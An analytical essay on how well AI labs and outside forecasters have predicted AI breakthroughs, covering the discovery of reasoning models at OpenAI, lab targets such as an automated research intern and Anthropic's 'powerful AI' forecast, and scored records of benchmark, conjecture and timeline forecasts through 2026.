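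Breakthroughs are so rare that even a good experiment might not detect a speed-up for years. Suppose they arrive once every two years on average and AI agents double the rate. A lab would expect three in the next three years instead of 1.5. But if the rate stayed the same, there would still be about a 19% chance of three or more, so three breakthroughs in three years would not be strong evidence of a speed-up. Counting smaller inventions such as Muon would give an answer sooner, but a forecaster would then have to assume that large ones respond to effort in the same way.

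## What AI labs expected and what happened

Breakthroughs are too rare to study statistically, so it helps to look closely at one and at what the people who made it had expected. Reasoning models are the best candidate because several of the researchers behind o1 have described in some detail what they thought beforehand.

### How OpenAI found reasoning models

Late in 2021, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI asked Noam Brown, who then built game-playing programs, when he expected AGI. Brown recalled the exchange in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He had answered that AGI was far off because language models had no general way to think before they responded. In poker and other games, letting his programs think first had helped as much as making them 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. He doubted that anyone could afford enough pretraining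 to make up for that missing ability. Sutskever agreed that pretraining alone would not be enough, but thought the ability might not be that hard to develop.

Brown had expected the problem to take at least a decade, according to TubeGraph's summary of his interview with the investment firm Redpoint. Researchers largely solved it in two or three years.

Brown did not know at the meal that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it. Their early work had some success but did not lead directly to a reasoning model. In a February 2023 interview with Imbue, *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown argued for using more computation on each answer. He was still at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and joined OpenAI later that year.

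In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the team describes years of research, much of which failed. Brown says OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through the setbacks. Lightman was less sure, having spent most of two and a half years trying to make language models better at mathematics. He and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for it.

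The team wanted a model that could notice its own mistakes and try another approach, and they discussed at length how to build that in. Eventually they decided to try the simplest thing as a baseline, which was to let the model think for longer. After many fixes, a model trained this way beat all the special-purpose systems on mathematics tests. When Lightman read its working, he saw that it would get stuck, write that something was wrong, and go back to look for a better approach. He had not expected this from a program that produces one piece of text after another. Brown says this and similar abilities appeared almost by themselves once the model had time to think.

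Brown dates the conclusive signs to October or November 2023. OpenAI didn't announce o1 until September 2024, so outsiders spent most of a year trying to predict a discovery OpenAI had already made.

### The team grew afterwards

OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning*, a podcast interview with Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before moving to the coding company Cursor. Most of this growth came after the discovery, as OpenAI turned o1 into a product and needed people for safety, tooling and deployment.

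The figures for the team's size are rough. In the Latent Space interview, Nair says he lost track of it, and when the host describes the original o1 group as a dozen people, he replies that the full list of contributors was more like 50 to 100. With either figure, a graph of headcount against progress would wrongly suggest that hiring produced the progress, when a small group found the method and the company hired because it worked.

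Nair says the first models trained this way were small and no better overall than OpenAI's existing models. They attracted attention because their reasoning was unusually accurate and they scored higher in mathematics than models of that size should have without much more pretraining. OpenAI then gave the method more and more computing power. This fits a pattern in which labs put modest effort into searching for a method until they have one to scale. It is little evidence of whether 300 people would have found the method sooner, since nobody tried that.

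### Agreement on the direction, disagreement on the date

In 2021, Brown and Sutskever agreed on what was missing, but their estimates of how long it would take to find differed severalfold. Brown's estimate was about five times the actual time if the discovery came in October 2023, or about three and a half times if the announcement is used as the date instead.

It is hard to say how bad a miss this was, because he gave no probability. If "at least a decade" meant even odds of a longer wait, and the chance of discovery was the same every year, his estimate implied about a 13% chance of discovery within two years. Events that unlikely are common, so the early discovery would not show that his estimate was wrong. If he was 90% sure of a longer wait, the implied chance was about 2%, and his estimate was probably wrong.

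Sutskever's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. By Brown's account, he gave no date. If his view amounted to even odds of a discovery within three years, he would have given it a 37% chance within two years, about three times Brown's 13%. Someone who had trusted the two men equally in 2021 should now favour Sutskever's judgement by about three to one. That is some evidence that he can date discoveries, but far from proof. He also knew about OpenAI's early experiments, and Brown did not.

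Researchers did agree on a direction, but more vaguely than it seems in hindsight. Many at OpenAI wanted a method that learned more from limited data, because they expected to run out of text before they ran out of chips. They were not thinking mainly about longer answers. Some at OpenAI had believed in reinforcement learning for much longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor scaled it up when the conventional wisdom was that it didn't scale, which led to the company's program for the video game Dota. He credits them, Sutskever and a colleague named Lukasz with the initial ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough. OpenAI was already working on Dota in 2017, when Nair was an intern there, so someone who believed in reinforcement learning then would have waited about six years to be proved right.

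Much of that wait was for better pretrained models. Brown compares a weak model to a pigeon that gets no better at chess however long it thinks. He guesses that the same method on GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, though he also thinks the discovery could have come somewhat earlier. In 2021, someone who knew how good the pretrained model needed to be could have extrapolated progress in pretraining to estimate the earliest possible date, but researchers learned this only once they had a model that was good enough.

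Forecasting became much easier after the discovery. Nair says that by early 2024 it was fairly predictable that the method would do extremely well in the international olympiads in mathematics and programming, as it did in 2025. Progress felt smooth inside the company, with each experiment adding a little, while the press described leaps and stalls.

Brown's outlook has changed a great deal. He now believes the remaining research questions are no harder than the ones already solved. But he sees one good argument for longer timelines. A model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to evaluate, and researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment.

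### Directions that labs backed and dropped

People tell the story of o1 because it worked. Whether leaders look wise or stubborn for funding a direction through years of failure depends on whether it eventually succeeds, so this case can't show how often such conviction is right. Estimating that also requires looking at the projects that failed.

Robotics was one of OpenAI's largest early projects. Nair remembers that in the summer of 2017 the company had robotics, Dota and about 15 interns. Ilge Akkaya, who later worked on o1, joined the robotics team because she thought robots were the way to AGI. She told Sequoia Capital that things then "hit roadblocks" and that she had been wrong about the path several times. The company dropped the work, but it had a robotics team again by the end of 2025.

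That return makes it hard to say whether robotics counts as a failed direction. Reinforcement learning also looked like a dead end for a while. Brown recalls that it was the fashionable field from about 2015 to 2019, and that many researchers lost faith in it when GPT-3 did so well without it. A list of failed directions written in 2021 might have included reinforcement learning for general intelligence. Robots may still turn out to matter as much as OpenAI first believed, but a prediction that comes true ten years late is still wrong about the date.

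Other failures were less visible. Nair did his doctorate in academic reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022, when researchers were excited about methods that learn from data collected by an earlier version of the program and thought they were making a lot of progress. He now thinks researchers had mostly tuned their methods to fit their benchmarks, without quite intending to, and that little of the work is in use. Brown had a similar experience with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. His team's program reached roughly the top tenth of human players, but techniques designed for that game stopped producing improvements, and he concluded that it was better to look for a general method from the start.

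Nobody outside OpenAI has a full list of what it tried, so outsiders can't calculate its success rate. If the company felt sure about five directions in 2017 and one led to a breakthrough within seven years, then a direction it felt sure about had about a 20% chance of success over that period. Those odds would be valuable to a company that can fund all five directions, but much less useful to a forecaster who has to predict when a particular one will succeed.

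### The delays to GPT-5

Labs can also be late with work that needs no new idea. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion and intended as GPT-5, was behind schedule. Microsoft had expected it around mid-2024, but at least two long training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Altman then said GPT-5 would arrive within months and combine OpenAI's chatbots with its reasoning models. In April he delayed it by a few more months, partly because combining everything was harder than the company had expected. It came out in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4.

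Orion was an attempt to scale up a known method, so it should have been easy to forecast. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately. But a scaling law predicts how good a model will be if the training run goes well, and it doesn't predict how many runs will go badly first. Orion came late, and the discovery that Brown had expected to take a decade came early, which is the opposite of what an outsider could reasonably have expected in 2022.

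### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two target dates for automating its own research. Pachocki said on a livestream that the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026. The second target, for March 2028, is a fully autonomous researcher that can run its own projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

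The Information called this a "very specific prediction", but OpenAI presented the dates as goals. Pachocki said that the company used them to plan and organise its work, and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* recounts that when someone asked Altman when AGI would come, he offered the March 2028 goal instead, because the term AGI had become overloaded. A goal with a date is easy to confuse with a forecast. A team may aim for a date it has a 30% chance of meeting because the deadline motivates people.

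On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the date of March 2028 for the second goal, which it described as a researcher that can work under human supervision. Altman had earlier called this goal "a true automated AI researcher", and The Decoder had described it as "fully autonomous". OpenAI's new description sounds less ambitious than The Decoder's.

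The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours, and an intern who failed that often would need a lot of supervision. But the company asked for well-defined tasks under human direction, and its agents clearly do many of those, so the claim seems fair on a generous reading. However, OpenAI set the goal, defined it in detail only when the deadline came, and judged the result itself.

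Even if the claim is true, the company could have set this date by extending the existing trend, without foreseeing any discovery. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours in August 2025. If that doubled every 131 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, it would grow to about 24 hours, or three working days, by September 2026.

The same calculation gives about 11 working weeks by March 2028, and the faster growth METR has measured more recently would give over half a year. Human researchers do projects of that length. However, an automated researcher also has to choose which projects are worth doing, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's staff still saw the biggest weakness there.

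### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025. In a post about its AI policy recommendations to the White House, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

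In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt collected the company's statements and found that they varied a lot in strength. Anthropic's post said it expected such systems, while the document it submitted said they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's earlier essay had said only that such a system could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's forecast as a probability of around 50%. In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought things were "pretty well on track" for someone to be able to build such a system by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Clark in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* and said he would be very surprised if that happened.

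His own figure was 6%. He made the forecast testable by listing what powerful AI should be able to do. The most important item is carrying out AI research at least as fast as people would, with virtually no human help. He counts the forecast as wrong if AI obviously cannot do any of the things on his list by the start of July 2027.

He also worked backwards to set intermediate milestones. If powerful AI finished training in March 2027, then by March 2026 AI should succeed at most engineering tasks that take an employee a day. By June it should succeed at most tasks that take two weeks, by September at most tasks that take many months, and by December it should do virtually all research engineering. Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in this schedule.

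His main argument was that METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only about 16 hours at the end of 2026. A lab could beat the trend with a massive breakthrough, but he thought those happened roughly once a decade and that the trend already included the smaller ones. He also doubted that faster engineering would help enough. By his estimate, making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

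Progress since then has fallen between the two forecasts, but exactly where depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours, two and a half times what Greenblatt's trend gave for December. He halves METR's figures to allow for the messiness of work inside a company, which leaves 20 hours. On the schedule he drew up for Anthropic, AI should have reached that level around late April, so progress was about five months behind schedule. But if OpenAI's internal success rates are the better measure, agents had not reached the schedule's March milestone by October, and Greenblatt's slower forecast was about right.

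Anthropic's expectations look better when judged by the effect on research. METR's estimates imply that by the autumn AI had sped up the company's progress by about two thirds. Greenblatt had expected engineers to be only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year, and he associated a similar speed-up in progress, 70%, with engineers working ten times as fast. Some Anthropic employees did report working that much faster, though METR gives their answers very little weight. Greenblatt may have been right about how much engineering matters but too pessimistic about how soon it would speed up, or AI may be helping with more than engineering.

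As of early December 2026, powerful AI as Amodei described it has not arrived. AI systems can now prove famous unsolved theorems, which was one part of his description. But people still direct the development of Anthropic's models, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The company's forecast of "early 2027" could still come true in the next few months, or by the end of June on Greenblatt's generous reading.

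If the date passes without powerful AI, this will be weak evidence about who forecasts better. Greenblatt gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic, on his interpretation, gave it 50%, so it would favour him by less than two to one. If powerful AI arrives in time, that would favour Anthropic by about eight to one. This is why Greenblatt complained that the company made few intermediate predictions, since a dozen smaller forecasts would have shown much more than one large one.

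In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed in November that this had not happened, even at Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. So at Anthropic the prediction came true between a couple of months and a year late, but it is unclear whether Amodei meant code at Anthropic or everywhere.

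### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 2, 2026, the company wrote in the prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

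A safety rule that waited for observed results could come into force too late. Infobae reports that Anthropic's data on its own pace arrive with a delay, so the company might not recognise a large acceleration until after it had happened. But a rule based on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not publish the forecast of future models behind the decision, and if the pace of progress fails to double, the company can say that it was being careful.

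This prediction is still more informative than most by AI companies because it concerns the near future, it refers to a defined quantity, and METR had estimated only days earlier that the company's pace had roughly doubled. But the threshold concerns how fast models improve, so meeting it doesn't mean that Anthropic expects a particular discovery or knows when one will come.

### Incentives and private data

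Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the document offering its shares at $70 to $78 each. At $78, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. With commitments that large, it needs investors to believe that its models will keep getting much better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

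Labs do not always exaggerate. A prediction that attracts investors can also alarm regulators, and Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers quite a lot, and METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic's commitments are some evidence that it believes its predictions, since $70.7 billion of them falls due by September 2027 and a company that privately expected a stall would be reckless to sign them. But they show that Anthropic expects strong demand for computing, which is a much weaker belief than expecting powerful AI by a given month.

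Labs also know things that outsiders don't. Nair once went to a conference on AI progress where people were betting on how models would score on two very hard tests. They estimated scores of around 20% in 2027, but OpenAI already had unreleased models that did better. Many of these people expected enormous change from AI in the long run, but their estimates were still about two years too late because they could not see the latest results.

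That advantage may be large only around a discovery. Nair thought that by the end of 2025 competition had cut the usual gap between a lab's internal and public models to a month or two. With a gap that short, an outsider who follows public releases is at little disadvantage in predicting the next few years of a steady trend. But a lab with an unreleased discovery like the first reasoning model knows far more than anyone else and has strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

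People can see the data without understanding it. Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before o1 was announced. The colleague had thought others at OpenAI were overrating the new models. When o1 came out, people at the competitor were astonished, and that lab changed its whole research agenda.

Two former OpenAI leaders also disagree about whether AGI needs another breakthrough. Bob McGrew, who was the company's head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that it does not. Sutskever, who helped start the company's work on reasoning, thinks something fundamental about how models learn is still missing. Both watched reasoning models go from an uncertain research project to a working method, but whatever private information they had was not enough to settle whether another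 discovery is needed, let alone when it would come.

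## How outside forecasters have done

Outside forecasters have less information than the labs do, but their record is easier to check because contests and prediction markets require a probability and a closing date. Some of their forecasts date from before reasoning models and some from after, so the record also gives some idea of how much failing to foresee a discovery reduces a forecaster's accuracy.

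### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems that his group had released. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was too hard for models. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who competed for $5,000 per question, expected a score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even by then.

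A reader of his post pointed out that the forecasters had little to go on. The only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which answered without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. Researchers introduced both methods after the contest opened, and Google's Minerva used both to set the record. Even without voting, its score was far above the forecast. Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the final score would have been much lower and the forecasters would have looked far more accurate.

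Missing these discoveries explains most of the error, but the forecasters could have left more room for surprises. The same reader recalled that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The forecasts were too narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, didn't have that limit on a longer-term question, but it gave only about a one in four chance that models in 2026 would beat the score Minerva reached in 2022.

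Another reader noticed that the surprise had hardly changed a similar forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked in 2022 about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In a public exchange begun in 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Someone who had trusted all of them equally should now favour Yudkowsky over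 Christiano by about two to one on this kind of question, and over the superforecasters by about seven to one.

The tournament also asked about three language-model benchmarks. Across these and the olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. The four failures are not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

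The participants overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the program either.

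Olympiad results became much easier to forecast once reasoning models existed. In 2025, models won gold without solving the hardest problem. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem that year, and in July several systems got perfect scores, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Famous conjectures

In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI might resolve "mildly interesting conjectures" within a year. He thought the open problems AI had already solved were about as hard as medium or easier olympiad problems.

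Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether an AI would settle one of 129 conjectures on a Wikipedia list. In *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, they put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 18% in October 2025 and 13% in December. Their estimate rose to 29% by April 2026 and was down to 21% in June.

In July, Anthropic's Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if a function built from polynomials passes a particular test for being reversible near every point, then another polynomial function reverses it everywhere. A counterexample is hard to find, but checking one takes only routine algebra.

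Under the market's rules, a valid proof by an AI makes every later year resolve "yes", and a disproof settles a conjecture just as fully. The AI must have done more than 90% of the work, and most mathematicians must accept the result. In March 2026 the market's creator added that a proof resting on human work less than three months old might count as a collaboration. The Jacobian result should be enough on an ordinary reading, and AI has since settled other problems on the list, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

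The traders' 13% chance of at least one AI solution looks low even next to the ordinary pace of mathematics. Bergal's half-life of 117 years implies that mathematicians would settle about 0.8 of 129 typical conjectures in 13 months. The 13% corresponds to an expected 0.14, so the traders expected AI to settle conjectures at about a sixth of mathematicians' historical rate. That was a reasonable guess in December 2025, when AI had settled none of the conjectures on the list.

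The forecast also came from very few people. Manifold counted 31 forecasters on the question in June. In April, its prices gave a 68% chance of a solution before 2032 but a 66% chance before 2033, and nobody had corrected the error. The chance for 2033 should have been at least as high, because anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033.

A panel of specialists also expected progress to be slower than it was. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carried a million-dollar prize (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If the chance was the same every year, this implies about 6% for the first year.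 OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year after the survey. The dispute over who had the central idea matters little here, because the question also counted substantial help.

That is the one clear result so far from a panel that is still new. In spring 2026, the panel asked its members one of its original questions again for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

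### Scores near zero

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of the puzzle tests from François Chollet's foundation, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Sceptics sometimes treat a lack of progress on one benchmark as evidence that progress in general is an illusion. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* made this argument using ARC-AGI-2, saying that a chart of successive GPT models' scores would be mostly a flat line.

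Scores rose faster on the next test, ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A forecast of 90% by the end of the year would be right or wrong depending on which set-up the question specified.

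A flat line of scores near zero is poor evidence about future scores because the scoring gives no credit for partial progress. The essay also makes the fair point, which ARC Prize accepts, that even a score of 100% would not show that a system is AGI. But that doesn't make the flat line a better predictor of what models would do next.

### Predictions for 2025

Forecasts that overestimated the pace of AI progress are easiest to find among predictions for 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

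| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
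| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench and the growth of public concern about AI. Some of those who gave the highest figures for concern expected AI to have visible effects on jobs that year, and it didn't. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, partly because they wrongly expected labs to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

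The survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, and their median forecast was 3.4 times that. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same multiple of that would be nearly $22 billion, so the old figure explains about two fifths of the forecast's shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

Predictions about AI agents are harder to score, because few people attached numbers to them. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. For programmers, *November Inflection* (2026) dates the change to November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could suddenly handle much harder coding problems. Outside programming, there was much less visible change by December.

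### Scoring a sceptic's forecast

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* that language models will become useful tools but will not lead to AGI. His claims are more specific than those of most sceptics, so they are worth scoring point by point.

| Ruthenis's forecast | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| FrontierMath probably "beaten" by the end of 2025 | Too fast: the best score was 40.7% |
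| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring smaller and smaller gains | Wrong for the models with those names |
| Reinforcement learning helps little where answers are hard to check | Partly right: models are still much weaker at open-ended research |
| Models fail outside the tasks they trained on | Doubtful, given the scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games |
| Agents break down in complex code and get stuck in games | Mostly wrong |
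| Reports of AI innovating on its own prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| More thinking time probably doesn't lead to "math being solved" | Depends on what "solved" means |
| Rival views lose their remaining plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong, even for Ruthenis |
| No AGI from language models; a different approach, probably in the 2030s | Open |

Ruthenis's prediction about GPT-5 and GPT-6 concerned models pretrained with hundreds or thousands of times more computation than GPT-4. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model. OpenAI gave those names to other models, so Ruthenis's claim about models of that scale remains largely untested. He was still wrong about what a model called GPT-6 would be able to do.

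The agents improved more than Ruthenis expected. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. In the comments under *A Bear Case*, one reader had complained that a model able to finish Pokémon at the first attempt would practically be AGI already, so finishing the game could hardly serve as an early test of the argument. Another reader doubted that this would take AGI, and seems to have been right.

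Ruthenis expected the evidence of 2025 to rule out the alternatives. In March, Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that language models would lead to something transformative after all. In a September comment on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025), Ruthenis still put the chance at about 20%, but was "more sure" than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

Ruthenis writes that if AI solves mathematics, this might invalidate the rest of the essay's predictions. This exception is the essay's most awkward feature because it sets aside the most likely way for the predictions to fail, which makes the essay hard to prove wrong. By mid-August, AI agents had found machine-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, and answers to much more famous ones followed. But several Millennium Prize problems are still open, and Ruthenis never defined "solved". Ruthenis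 was at least candid about the exception and about not being fully committed to the view.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they were never confident in any particular year, though many readers took the scenario as a confident prediction. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Newspapers later compared 2027 with the new medians and so reported a bigger delay than had taken place.

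AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The estimate is 58–66% when averaged over categories, but the median is 84% when each prediction is counted separately. Part of the miss came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. AI Futures Project staff said they made this error because METR had not yet published a study that found no speed-up.

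FutureSearch, a company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, had been more cautious. By its own account (FutureSearch, 2025), it expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted. A pace of 65% means taking about one and a half times as long, so on this rough comparison, actual progress in 2025 fell between the two forecasts, closer to the scenario's.

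At the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. They define this as the point where a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many other people had also pushed their dates back over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

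The dates then moved earlier three times:

- In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, which led Kokotajlo to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.
- In August the dates came slightly closer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two new ways of estimating them, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and finds that events were running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.
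- On November 10 all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

The August method is easy to reproduce. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would mean working about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching that gain takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. Nobody has measured any of these inputs well. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for each, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have favored values that confirmed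 their existing views.

The November change is based mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

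Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and this one is itself an estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2-fold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, since the labs had been describing the acceleration all along.

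Kokotajlo's even-odds date for automating programming moved by well over a year in about three months, on evidence about the speed of known methods. Revising a forecast in both directions is reasonable, since a forecaster who only ever moved one way would be ignoring something predictable, but a date that sensitive is too unstable for anyone to rely on much when planning. Since August the group has also forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

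### What the errors have in common

The forecasts for MATH and the olympiad failed mainly because researchers made discoveries that the forecasters had not allowed for. The 2025 survey came after o1, and its median benchmark forecasts were much closer to the actual results. This fits the idea that forecasting becomes easier once a method exists, but the comparison is imperfect because the survey forecasts were for only one year ahead and the olympiad forecasts were for three.

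The errors of 2026 are harder to classify. The conjecture traders and the AI Futures Project both knew about reasoning models and still expected too little, so they seem to have misjudged a known trend. But the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models also began to fall much faster early that year, and the company has not explained how. If a discovery caused this, the forecasters' errors were partly due to missing another discovery.

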